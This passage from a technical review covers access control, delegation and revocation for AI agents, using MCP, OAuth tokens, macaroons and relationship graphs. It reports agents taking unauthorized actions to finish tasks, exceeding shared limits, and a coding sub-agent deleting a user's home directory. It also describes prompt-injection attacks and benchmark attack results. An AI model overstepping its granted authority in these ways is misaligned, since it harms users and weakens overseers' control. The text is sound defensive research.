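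Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), revised in July, bases its rules on OAuth 2.1. Authorization is optional in MCP. The rules cover connections over HTTP, while servers that communicate with an agent through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead.

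When a client and server use these rules, the client must specify the server it is trying to reach in both its authorization request and its token request. The server must accept only tokens that the authorization server issued for it and must not pass them on to other services. The client must send the token in a header with every request, never in a web address.

These rules stop a calendar server that receives Alice's token from using it to read her mail. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the July revision also requires clients to check which authorization server has replied, if the reply identifies it. This helps prevent a client from sending a login code to the wrong server.

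The rules on scopes are looser. A client should request only the scopes it needs. If its token lacks one, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes the operation requires. The client then requests a new token with those scopes and the ones it requested before, such as "files:write" in addition to "files:read". This avoids repeated interruptions, but during a long session Planner's token may accumulate permissions from tasks it finished hours ago. A company could prevent this by starting a new authorization for each task, though the specification doesn't require it.

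The specification also doesn't require a token to identify a particular file or recipient. A server could define scopes that do, but the specification's examples are broad, and the standards it lists don't include RFC 9396. A mail server can therefore follow every rule and still accept a token that lets Mailer write to anyone.

### How a limit gets lost

In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, the system drops the policy's limits on content and recipient when it issues a token for "send mail". This breaks the condition that a system should let through only what the policy permits, which they write in full as:

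α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Applied to Alice's request, the symbols mean the following:

- P is the approved policy, and ⟦P⟧ is what it permits: sending plan-v3 to Alex Reed.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement the policy, here a token for "send mail".
- ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls let through, here any message to any address.
- α translates the mail service's operations into the terms of the policy, for example by matching an address to a person.

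The condition fails because the controls let through a message to Alex Moss, which the policy doesn't permit. How much of the limit survives depends on both the token and the service that checks it:

| What Mailer holds | plan-v3 to Alex Reed | plan-v3 to Alex Moss | Another file to Alex Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for "send mail" | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Token with RFC 9396 details that the mail service ignores | allowed | allowed | allowed |
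| Token with RFC 9396 details that the mail service checks | allowed | denied | denied |
| Macaroon with both caveats | allowed | denied | denied |

If the mail service can't check such details, the company can put a trusted component between Mailer and the service. This component would hold the broad token and forward only messages that match the policy. This works only if Mailer has no other way to reach the mail service.

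The translation α can also be wrong. An address that appears to belong to Alex Reed might forward his mail to the outside agency, so a check on the address alone would miss the disclosure. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe the data a tool may access or send, the possible recipients and the changes the tool may make. These contracts need regular updates. If a mail tool starts sending copies to an outside analytics company, its effects no longer fit the policy, even though its name and inputs may stay the same.

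### Theft, fixed contents and scattered records

Anyone who steals an ordinary access token can use it, because the service checks the token and not the sender. MCP limits the damage by tying each token to one server. A macaroon can carry caveats that restrict its use to one network address or a few seconds.

A token is safest outside the language model, where the model can't be tricked into revealing it. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system, a custodian holds the credentials, checks the user's approval and carries out the operation itself. The model could refer to a permission by a label, much as a program refers to an entry in its C-list. But a planted instruction can cause harm by getting Planner to use a token without stealing it, so the token's limits still matter.

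A token's contents are fixed when the authorization server issues it, but the facts behind it can change. If Alice leaves the launch team at noon, a token from that morning may still let Mailer send plan-v3 until it expires or someone revokes it. Checking the graph each time the token is used solves this problem but adds a lookup, and avoiding that lookup was one advantage of using tokens.

A fixed token also can't record how often Mailer has used it. Suppose Alice authorizes one email and the mail service stops responding. Mailer can't tell whether the email was sent, and its token still works, so a second attempt may send a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang recommend attaching the same identifier to every attempt so the service can recognize a repeat. They warn that an agent may change its plan after a failure and produce a request without the identifier. Trusted software should therefore assign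 the identifier to Alice's task rather than let the model create one for each attempt.

The objection about records is harder to answer. An auditor can use an access list or a graph to see who may open plan-v3, but capabilities are scattered among their holders. Miller and colleagues reply that, in the systems they favor, a program can pass a capability only to another program it already has a capability to contact. An auditor can follow these connections to find every program that could receive a given capability.

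That reply assumes that the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data. OAuth tokens and macaroons are strings of characters, so Mailer could paste one into an email. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion of the paper, Jerry Leichter objected more broadly that it answers each criticism of capabilities with an extension to the model (quoted in Frantz, 2015, *Capability Myths Demolished*). The objection is strongest for tokens, because the protections that Miller and colleagues describe don't extend to copied strings.

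Access lists can appear to enforce policies that nothing can enforce, as another post in the *Capability Myths Demolished* discussion points out. The list for plan-board may show that only Bob can open the file, but it can't show who has received a copy from him.

A company can keep a partial central record by using the graph to decide when to issue tokens. When Alice makes her request, trusted software checks that she may view plan-v3, issues a token limited to that file and Alex Reed's address, and records both limits with the task. An auditor can then find every task that received a token for plan-v3, but cannot find every agent that received a copy of the token.

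## Delegation from one agent to another

Planner relies on Mailer to send mail. When Planner passes that part of Alice's request to Mailer, Mailer needs some of the authority that Alice gave Planner. If Mailer then calls on a third agent, the delegation chain grows, and each added handoff could give an agent more authority than it needs.

### The narrowing rule

Let G₀ be everything Alice may do, G₁ the grant she gives Planner, and G₂ the grant Planner gives Mailer. The narrowing rule, which security researchers call attenuation, requires each grant to fit inside the one before it:

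G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀

| Principal | What the grant permits |
|---|---|
| Alice | view every file in the launch folder, send them to either Alex, and much else |
| Planner | search the launch folder and Alice's contacts, and send plan-v3 to Alex Reed |
| Mailer | send plan-v3 to Alex Reed |

If plan-v3 contains a planted instruction to send a copy to Alex Moss, Mailer may try to send one, but the enforcement point will refuse. Alice has the authority to send that copy herself, but that authority was not delegated to Mailer.

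*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a chain of any length stays within the user's original grant if every handoff obeys the rule. The proof is by induction, since a subset of a subset is still a subset. Obligations, by contrast, can only accumulate, so if Alice requires a log entry for every message, Mailer can't drop that requirement. The theorem assumes that each credential carries the limits themselves, rather than a label such as "send mail", and that the enforcement point can evaluate them.

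*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the same rule to budgets and expiry times, so Mailer's grant can't outlast Planner's. It also points out that software can't compare limits without a definition of what they mean. "Read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but a program can't determine that from the words alone.

Planner can only pass on permissions it holds, so its grant has to include sending plan-v3, even though Planner never sends mail. If a company doesn't want Planner to have this permission, trusted software can give Mailer its grant directly from Alice.

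### A chain in a graph

In a relationship graph, a delegation chain is a path of edges. Alice has a `delegatee` edge to Planner, and Planner has one to Mailer. Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting the length of such a path by defining the relation in layers, each of which follows one more edge. A limit of one handoff between agents could look like this:

```
type user
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent]
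    define can_execute_0: delegatee
    define can_execute_1: can_execute_0 or can_execute_0 from delegatee

type agent
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent]
    define can_execute_0: delegatee
```

For Alice, `can_execute_0` contains only Planner. `can_execute_1` adds the agents to which Planner has delegated, so it also contains Mailer. If Mailer delegates to an archiving agent, that agent is in neither set, and a rule based on `can_execute_1` gives it no access. Each extra handoff needs another layer, so this approach is practical only for small limits. A depth limit restricts how many times authority can be handed on but not which permissions are included, so Mailer could still have every permission Planner has after a single handoff.

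OpenFGA's task model controls what travels. A sub-agent starts with no permissions, and Planner's software can give it some in either of two ways:

- **Share the task.** Mailer joins task:41 and gets all its permissions, including searching Alice's contacts.
- **Create a narrower task.** Mailer gets a new task:42, which permits only sending plan-v3 to Alex Reed.

Sharing a task makes sense when two agents do the same work, such as two copies of Planner searching different folders. Mailer does different work, so it should have its own task. But OpenFGA's sample models don't link the new task to the old one, so a faulty program could give task:42 a permission that task:41 lacks. To prevent this, the company can record task:41 as the parent of task:42 and have the enforcement point check that both tasks have the permission. Mailer can then use only the permissions that both tasks have, even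 if somebody writes the wrong tuple.

### A chain in a token

With macaroons, each agent narrows the token by adding caveats before passing it on. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses a chain of signed tokens instead. Planner signs a child token for Mailer, and the verifier works back from that token to the original one, checking at each step that the signature is valid and the limits are no wider than the parent's. The system treats a request to widen authority as malformed. It also sets depth limits by type of agent, so a company could let planning agents delegate to mail agents but prevent mail agents from delegating further.

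Verification needn't take long. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a technical report on cA2A, a similar scheme, that gives a verification time of about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff.

Many companies already have OAuth, and its standard method for such handoffs is RFC 8693, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Mailer presents the token it received to the authorization server, proves its own identity and asks for a new token to use with the mail service. The new token might contain:

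```
{
  "aud": "https://mail.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mailer",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` claim identifies Alice. The outer `act` claim identifies Mailer as the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies Planner as an earlier actor. A longer chain would have more nested `act` claims, with the earliest agent in the innermost.

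Under the standard, a server that receives the token must base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in this chain are "informational only". The mail service can therefore record that Planner took part, but it can't refuse the message on the grounds that Planner isn't on an approved list. The authorization server would have to apply such a rule before issuing the token.

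The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower, either. It suggests using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but an authorization server that issues a broad "mail.send" token on every exchange still complies. The nested claims list the agents that passed the request along, but not what each was permitted to do.

### The same user and the same path

Bob has also delegated to Planner, so a path from him through Planner to Mailer could let Alice's request reach plan-board. To prevent this, the check has to start from the requesting user and keep that user fixed at every step of the chain.

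Fixing the user still isn't enough if Alice has several agents. Suppose she also uses a newsletter agent called Herald, which delegates to Mailer too:

| Path | What Mailer may do |
|---|---|
| Alice → Planner → Mailer | send plan-v3 to Alex Reed |
| Alice → Herald → Mailer | send the newsletter to Alex Moss |

If the enforcement point checks separately whether Mailer may send plan-v3 for Alice and whether it may write to Alex Moss for Alice, both checks pass. Mailer could then send the plan to the agency, which neither path permits.

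*Agent-ZTA* (2026) avoids this by defining authority separately for each path. If π is a path and C(e) is the set of operations that edge e permits, then the authority D(π) that an agent has through that path satisfies:

D(π) ⊆ ⋂ C(e), for every edge e on π

The system permits only what every limit along a single delegation path allows, and it never combines permissions from different paths. Mailer's call would carry the label task:42, and trusted records would link that task to task:41 and to Alice. Herald's delegation would belong to another task, so it would not affect this call.

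The enforcement point must also refuse a request if this link is missing. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a production system in which a gateway limited each session to one workspace. When the gateway failed to link a session to its workspace, it fell back to the user's general login, and later requests reached resources outside the workspace even though nobody had attacked the system. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead.

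### How limits get lost between agents

Surapani and colleagues find that early proposals agree that authority should narrow at every handoff, but they consider this an intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus. A large experiment suggests that the method of narrowing matters a lot.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 600 ordinary office tasks with no planted instructions. In each task, the user asked for some work but reserved certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter without faxing it, even though it had access to the fax tool. The study compared agents under one or more supervisors with networks of equal peers.

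| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and workers | 93.9–98.6% | 2.7–19.8% |
| Peer networks | 85.7–87.0% | 0.6–0.8% |

A single agent took unauthorized actions in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The deeper teams also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth may not be the only cause. Still, the agents had no reason to break the rules except to finish the job, and the user's restriction often got weaker or disappeared as one agent described the task to the next.

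Xu and colleagues then tested two defenses. The first compared every pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorized actions with every set of models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed down the chain a policy that could only become narrower. It blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

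This result is consistent with the narrowing rule, which only forbids a grant from growing and doesn't specify how to work out a smaller one. The second defense probably did poorly because mistakes build up. If one handoff drops a permission the task needs, no later agent can restore it. Mailer's case is easier because the single file and address are clear before the handoff. For vaguer work, a company can keep the user's grant in trusted storage, check every action against it, and narrow it further only where software can identify what the next agent needs.

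Xu and colleagues report an incident in which an agent had no such limit. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to the agent's full access to the file system, which the request had not authorized.

### Bounded Agents

A sequence of actions can do harm even when each action passes its own check. For example, an agent allowed to read confidential files and send external email can email a confidential file to an outsider. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines the narrowing rule with a record of the actions already taken in a session.

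A scope S in this system has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a set X of pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. When one agent delegates to another, trusted software combines the first agent's scope with the scope that the second agent's role allows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permitted sets can only shrink, and the set of forbidden pairs can only grow. The session also has six budgets, which cap the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible effects, the amount of computation and three other measures of risk. An agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so delegating doesn't reset the count.

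Whoever starts the session declares its intent Ψ, which lists the resources (R_Ψ) and action types (A_Ψ) that the task calls for. Muruaga proves that this declaration can't add to the scope.

1. Before the session starts, the software confirms that R_Ψ ⊆ R and A_Ψ ⊆ A.
2. Suppose the intent permits an action. Its resource is in R_Ψ and its type is in A_Ψ.
3. By step 1, the resource is also in R and the type is also in A, so the scope permits the action too.

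For Alice's request, Planner's scope might cover the whole launch folder, while the declared intent covers only plan-v3. The only restriction that intent can loosen is the ban on a forbidden pair of actions, which the system can lift for the session if the intent explicitly includes both. The proof covers resources and action types, but not this exception.

The ban on pairs has its own theorem. If X includes at least one pair that each forbidden outcome requires, no permitted sequence of actions can produce that outcome. To produce it, an agent would need to perform both actions in the pair. By the time it tried the second, the first would be in the session history, and the check would refuse. The result depends on three assumptions:

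- **The list is complete.** X covers every outcome that the company wants to prevent, and each of those outcomes needs a pair of actions. Scope alone has to stop a single harmful action.
- **The system admits one action at a time.** Otherwise, one agent could read a file while another sends mail, and neither check would find the other action in the history.
- **The list stays fixed during the session.** Any exceptions for declared intent have to be in place before work begins.

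Muruaga tested the system on the public benchmarks InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). In the AgentDojo attack tests, software inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results don't depend on whether a model would have resisted the attack.

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
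| The same, with one pair missing from X | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent: a single harmful action | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| ASB: all attacks | 100% | 15.0% |

The second row shows how much depends on a complete list. The third shows what the system can't do because it checks the type of action, not the details of each call. In separate AgentDojo runs, the task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a user approving sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when the simulated user denied them. Checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, and all 99 test chains of two to eight handoffs behaved as the model predicts. However, Muruaga designed the most demanding attacks and presents no data from a company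 using the system.

Suppose the company forbids both reading confidential files and sending external mail in the same session. If Planner reads plan-v3 and picks Alex Moss by mistake, the ban stops the message. If Alice does mean Alex Moss, her declared intent has to lift the ban. After that, only the limits on resources, not the session history, can stop a second confidential file from going to the agency.

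An attacker can also read data in one session and send it in another. Muruaga's system allows this because it keeps a separate history for each session.

### Limits that several agents share

The narrowing rule applies to one chain at a time, but an agent can delegate to several others at once. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, letting each buy one. Each grant is within the original permission, and each agent stays within its grant, but together they buy two items.

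The missing requirement is a limit on the total. If B is what remains of the parent's budget and bᵢ is the share given to child i, then *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

Telling agents about a limit doesn't reliably enforce it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a joint limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded it in all five runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. They never exceeded it when software outside the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command. Five runs per version is a small sample, but the last result follows from the design.

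A counter can also fail if checking it and changing it are separate steps. OpenFGA's condition for limiting tool calls compares the maximum with a current count that the calling program supplies. If two agents check at the same moment, both can report a count of zero and both can pass. A reliable counter works like this:

1. The first purchasing agent asks to reserve one item.
2. The counter confirms that one item remains and subtracts it, in a single indivisible step.
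3. The second agent asks, and the counter refuses because nothing remains.
4. If the shop confirms the purchase, the reservation becomes permanent. If the shop confirms that the purchase failed, the item becomes available again.

When the shop doesn't reply, the counter should keep the item reserved, because the purchase may have gone through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the mistake a controller makes when it stops waiting, assumes that the worker has failed and refunds the budget. Another agent can then spend the same allowance again.

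Every agent has to contact a shared counter before each limited action, and work stops if the counter is unavailable. An unanswered request can tie up the whole budget until somebody finds out what happened. The alternative is to divide the budget in advance and have each agent keep its own count. That works well for 20 commands, but one agent may run out while another has plenty left, and two agents can't split a single purchase. For Alice's one email, the simplest solution is to give only one agent permission to send it.

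### Permitted reads that reveal a secret

Information can add up in the same way as purchases. Suppose plan-board contains a launch date that Alice isn't supposed to know. Planner asks one agent to read the venue bookings and another to read the advertising schedule. Alice is allowed to read both. A third agent works out the date from the two and tells her, although no agent has opened plan-board.

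*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls this aggregation inference. If a function f combines permitted documents d₁ to dⱼ into a result r, permission to read each document doesn't settle whether the user may have r:

r = f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ)

People could always make such inferences, and managers of statistical databases have long worried about them. Agents make the problem harder because they may choose the documents during the task, and because f is a language model whose behavior nobody has specified exactly. The paper describes an attack in which an apparently legitimate request breaks down into subtasks that look harmless but together violate policy. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios.

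The paper describes the general problem as unsolved but suggests partial measures. A company can forbid particular combinations of sources and record which documents contributed to each answer. Muruaga's forbidden pairs don't help here, because both agents perform the same type of action, a read. The company would need a rule about these two documents, and somebody would have to foresee that together they reveal the date.

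*FactGate* (2026), a gateway between agents and a database, keeps one record of the facts received by all the agents working on a task and limits the total. A fact that two agents request counts only once, and an agent can't get around the limit by splitting its questions among helpers. In the prototype, a person has to approve every new grant, so agents can't delegate on their own. A limit on the number of facts can also fail to protect a secret, since two facts may be enough to reveal a launch date.

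Narrow grants can cause the opposite problem, an answer that leaves out something important. In another example from *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The agent that gathers documents can't open a restricted memo about one of these liabilities. The analyst may receive a partial summary, but presenting it as complete would be misleading. Each agent therefore has to pass on the fact that something is missing, unless that fact is itself secret.

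### When the agents belong to different organizations

So far, one company has run the graph, the counters and the enforcement points. Ibrahim and Li state this assumption, saying that their design needs a central trust domain that all the agents can reach. If an outside company runs Mailer, its servers can't query the graph that shows what Alice may view. They also may not recognize the name "plan-v3", and their "send" permission may include sending copies to an archive.

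The request then has to carry the permission in a form that both companies interpret the same way. Alice's company signs a token, and the mail company has to decide whether to trust that signature and for which users. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, says that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent agents acting for people across organizations.

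*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), another draft, proposes rules for preserving a chain when one server exchanges a token issued by another. A company chooses whether each recipient sees the whole chain, a selected part, or only the current actor. It also chooses what evidence supports the chain. The simpler option is for the authorization server to vouch for it. For stronger evidence, each agent signs a proof of its own step, so an auditor can later confirm that the agent took part.

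Hiding part of the chain protects business secrets, such as which contractors a company uses, but it limits what the recipient can check. If the mail company accepts requests only from approved planning agents, it has to see that Planner was in the chain. Even verifying the full chain doesn't show whether the message is safe or the transaction is sensible. Prasad and colleagues exclude those questions from their design.

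There is little evidence yet on how well cross-company controls work. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulated agents from several organizations that were allowed to read but not change each other's data. Checking every tool call against such rules stopped 71% of unauthorized delegations, up from 16%. The rule against changes covered only one database command, so it missed cases where the agent didn't use that command. The simulation also had a single monitor that could observe every organization's calls, which competing companies are unlikely to accept.

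Shared limits are also harder to enforce across companies. Each company may be unwilling to depend on the other's counter, so they usually have to divide the limit in advance. Alice's company could give the mail company a token for one message and let it keep count locally. Alice's company must not give a second provider the same allowance unless it knows that the first can no longer use it.

Alice's company can avoid much of this for her email by making the decisions itself. Its software checks her permission, confirms Alex Reed's address, and gives the mail company a copy of plan-v3 with a token that allows one message to that address. The mail company doesn't need access to the launch folder or to know who may view what. But it does receive the plan's contents, and Alice's company can control what happens to that copy only through a contract.

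## Withdrawing a delegation while work is under way

Suppose Planner has already passed Alice's email to Mailer when she spots an error in the plan and types "Stop." What this can achieve depends on how far the message has got:

| State of the message | What withdrawing permission can still do |
|---|---|
| Mailer hasn't started | the next check fails and nothing leaves the company |
| Waiting in a queue | stop it, if the queue checks permission again before sending |
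| Sent to the mail service, no answer yet | block a second attempt, but not undo the first |
| Delivered | prevent further messages, but not recall this one |

"Stop" can be ambiguous too. Alice may want to cancel this email, stop everything Planner is doing for her, or revoke Planner's access. Software can pause all her tasks and then ask which she meant, because a pause is usually easy to undo.

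Telling an agent to stop, unlike withdrawing its permission, works only if the agent or service cooperates. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) makes canceling a request optional, and the protocol's *Tasks* extension for long-running work adds a method for canceling a task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a service can acknowledge a cancellation while work it has already queued or handed to others continues. If Mailer's permission is withdrawn, the enforcement point refuses its next action whether or not Mailer cooperates.

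### Which later grants fall

Alice gave Planner a permission, and Planner passed it on to Mailer. If Alice withdraws her grant, the system needs a rule for what happens to Planner's grant to Mailer. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, gave one for System R, an IBM research database in which users could let others read or change a table and pass that permission on. Their rule is that after a withdrawal, permissions must be the same as if the withdrawn grant had never been made.

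Suppose Bob has also let Planner send plan-v3, so two paths lead to Mailer:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 10 | Alice lets Planner send plan-v3 |
| 15 | Planner lets Mailer send plan-v3 |
| 20 | Bob lets Planner send plan-v3 |

At time 25, Alice withdraws her grant. The system then works through the consequences:

1. It deletes Alice's grant to Planner.
2. It finds the earliest permission that Planner still has, which is Bob's from time 20.
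3. It looks for grants that Planner made before then, and finds the one to Mailer from time 15. Without Alice, Planner would have had nothing to pass on at that time.
4. It deletes Mailer's permission, then repeats the process for anything Mailer has granted.

Planner can still send plan-v3 because of Bob, but Mailer can't. If Bob had delegated at time 5, Mailer would have kept its permission.

The timestamps also prevent two agents from keeping a permission by granting it to each other. If Mailer had granted the permission back to Planner at time 18, each agent would still have a grant from the other after Alice withdrew hers. But Planner's grant to Mailer came before time 18, so Mailer's grant could not be its source, and the system would delete both.

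For Alice, however, the result depends on when Bob delegated, which has nothing to do with her email. Griffiths and Wade called this "unattractive but acceptable" if the person withdrawing doesn't care whether the last recipient keeps access. For people who do care, they proposed labeled grants. If Alice labels her grant and Planner passes it on under the same label, withdrawing her grant also removes Mailer's labeled permission, whatever Bob has granted. An agent system can use the task as the label.

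*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a kind of withdrawal that leaves later grants in place. This would suit a case where Alice changes jobs and the agents she set up for her old team should keep working. It would be wrong when a user says "Stop", because Mailer would carry on.

### Keeping access through another path

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for shared agents that ignores the order of grants. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one valid path still leads to it. If G is the graph of delegations and reach(G) is the set of agents that some path connects to a trusted starting point, then withdrawing delegation e removes access from:

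reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents whose every path used e. In the example, Mailer keeps its permission because the path from Bob through Planner is intact. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Bob delegated at time 5 | Bob delegated at time 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Wade, ordinary grants | Mailer keeps access | Mailer loses access |
| Griffiths and Wade, labeled grants | loses Alice's grant | loses Alice's grant |
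| VERA | keeps access | keeps access |
| Cut off everything below Alice's grant | loses access | loses access |

The last rule is simple, but it interrupts Bob's work too. Liu and colleagues tested 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another valid path. VERA kept the agent's access in every case, while cutting off everything below removed it in every case. Those results follow from the definitions, so the more useful finding is that 31 of 47 workflow graphs taken from third-party applications contained a step with more than one parent. This suggests that agents often have several sources of authority, although the graphs show how control passes between steps, which doesn't always mean a grant of authority.

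A company that searches only its own records can instead remove too little. In all 880 test withdrawals that should have affected another organization's agent, a search limited to one organization missed at least one affected agent. VERA therefore uses signed records that each organization can check for itself. Finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents, and checking the signatures took nearly half a second. The company does this once for each withdrawal, not on every tool call.

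If Alice and Bob withdraw their delegations at the same time, the system has to remove both before it looks for surviving paths. Neither withdrawal alone cuts Mailer off, because the other person's path remains. A system that calculates each result from the original graph and then combines them will leave Mailer with access that nobody now supports. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

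VERA's rule suits Mailer's general access, but Bob's delegation doesn't justify sending an email that Alice has stopped. Liu and colleagues accept that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule. The company can create one by applying VERA's rule to a smaller graph that contains only the grants made for Alice's task. Bob's delegation isn't in that graph, so Alice's withdrawal leaves no path to Mailer.

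### One deleted tuple, many fresh checks

A relationship graph makes the withdrawal itself easy. If the company records Mailer's task as a child of Planner's and requires both tasks to have permission, it can delete the one tuple that lets Planner's task send plan-v3. Mailer's next check then fails, and nobody has to find Mailer first. The same deletion would also stop agents further down the chain.

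For a withdrawal to take effect immediately, the system must check permission before every action. Griffiths and Wade observed that people use tables often and withdraw permission rarely, so most of these checks are unnecessary. System R saved time by working out a user's permissions on a table once per transaction, a group of commands that the database handles as a unit. A withdrawal during a transaction had no effect until the transaction ended. This approach works badly for an agent if permissions are worked out once per task, because a task can last for hours and Alice's "Stop" would do nothing until it was over.

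A fresh check also needs fresh data. Google's Zanzibar keeps copies of its tuples around the world, and a nearby copy may be a few seconds old. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem, and give two examples:

- Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add new material. If a check uses a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read the new material.
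- Alice removes Bob from a folder, then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. If the system applies the two changes in the wrong order, Bob can read those documents.

Checking the latest data every time would prevent this, but it would mean waiting for distant data centers and would make the system less reliable. Zanzibar instead uses consistency tokens, which its designers call "zookies":

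1. When Charlie saves the new material, the application checks his permission against the latest data and receives a token containing a timestamp.
2. The application stores the token with that version of the document.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the token with the check, and Zanzibar must use data at least as recent as the timestamp.

The check therefore can't miss Bob's removal, because the times must satisfy:

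T(removal) < T(new material) ≤ T(check)

Zanzibar can still use any copy that is recent enough. It could usually answer a check locally if the check's token was more than ten seconds old, and these checks were about 100 times as common as checks with newer tokens.

Alice's "Stop" falls outside this protection because it doesn't change the plan. If Mailer's check carries the token stored with plan-v3 last week, Zanzibar may use data from just before the withdrawal. Deleting a tuple also produces a token, and the enforcement point could send that token instead, but only if it has already received it. Checking the latest data every time, as Zanzibar does before it lets someone change a document, is simpler for outgoing mail, and the added delay probably matters little.

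### Tokens that outlive the decision

Deleting a tuple doesn't cancel an access token that Mailer already holds, but a short lifetime limits the damage. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many actions an agent could take after a withdrawal. If v is the number of actions per minute, TTL the token's lifetime and δ the time that news of the withdrawal takes to arrive, the estimate is:

v × (TTL + δ)

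An agent that sends four messages a minute, with a five-minute token and a delay of 30 seconds, could send 22 messages after Alice says stop. A one-minute token reduces that to six, but the agent must then renew it every minute and can't work while the server that issues tokens is down. Even one message is too many for Alice, so a short lifetime helps her only if the token expires before Mailer sends anything.

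The other remedy is to publish which credentials are no longer valid. A service can download a list of withdrawn certificates or ask a server about a particular one. A downloaded list may be out of date, while asking each time requires the lookup that the token was meant to avoid. Liu and colleagues also object that these methods withdraw a whole certificate rather than a single delegation. If Mailer uses one certificate for everyone, canceling that certificate stops Bob's work as well. Using a separate token for each task avoids this problem.

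OAuth has a standard way to withdraw a token, but Zhu and Wang explain that withdrawing it may leave other ways to act. Mailer may have used the token to obtain a second one or to schedule a job. A service may also have accepted a request that it won't check again before acting.

### Confirming that nothing is left

Even after an agent has stopped, Alice's company can't assume that her withdrawn permission will have no further effect. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that receives a successful reply to its cancellation, withdraws the agent's token and confirms that the agent's program has exited. However, a worker at another company can still act on a message that a queue there accepted earlier.

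They call the condition the controller needs "root-scoped authorization quiescence". The root is the original grant, here Alice's permission for this task. The condition holds when no covered service will accept any new action based on that grant, and the company has accounted for every relevant action that a service accepted earlier. Other work can continue, including anything the same agents are doing for Bob. The protocol works as follows:

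1. **Retire the grant.** A central ledger marks Alice's grant as withdrawn. From that moment, nobody can use it to create or enlarge a delegation, but agents that already have authority may still be able to act.
2. **Find what depends on it.** The system lists the tasks, tokens, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations that rely on the grant.
3. **Put up fences.** Each service where an action could take effect records a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses anything based on the old grant. It issues a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the fence.
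4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has a unique identifier. The system matches each one sent against a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report, and a separate program compares them. It issues a certificate only if the reports cover every service and agree.

The fence closes a gap that a fresh check can leave open, when permission disappears just after the check and just before the action. If k is an action that service p accepted under Alice's grant and bₚ is that service's fence, the certificate requires:

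k comes before bₚ in the log of p

One log records every accepted action in order, so the system never has to compare the clocks of two services. Mailer may still send the plan between steps 1 and 3, but a receipt will then record that it did.

When someone withdraws a grant, shared work can continue if the remaining grants are sufficient. The system records which sets of grants would be sufficient. If either Alice's or Bob's grant is enough and Alice withdraws hers, the job can switch to Bob's, but only through a recorded change that reruns the permission decision and leaves the job itself unchanged. If the job needs both grants, it has to stop. The company shouldn't list Bob's grant as an alternative for Alice's email, because the protocol could then correctly transfer the message to Bob's authority and send it despite her withdrawal.

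Zhu and Wang prove that the system never issues a false certificate if nine assumptions hold. They also built a test version with 17 cases. The most informative ones scheduled an action, sent a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action after the program had acknowledged the cancellation:

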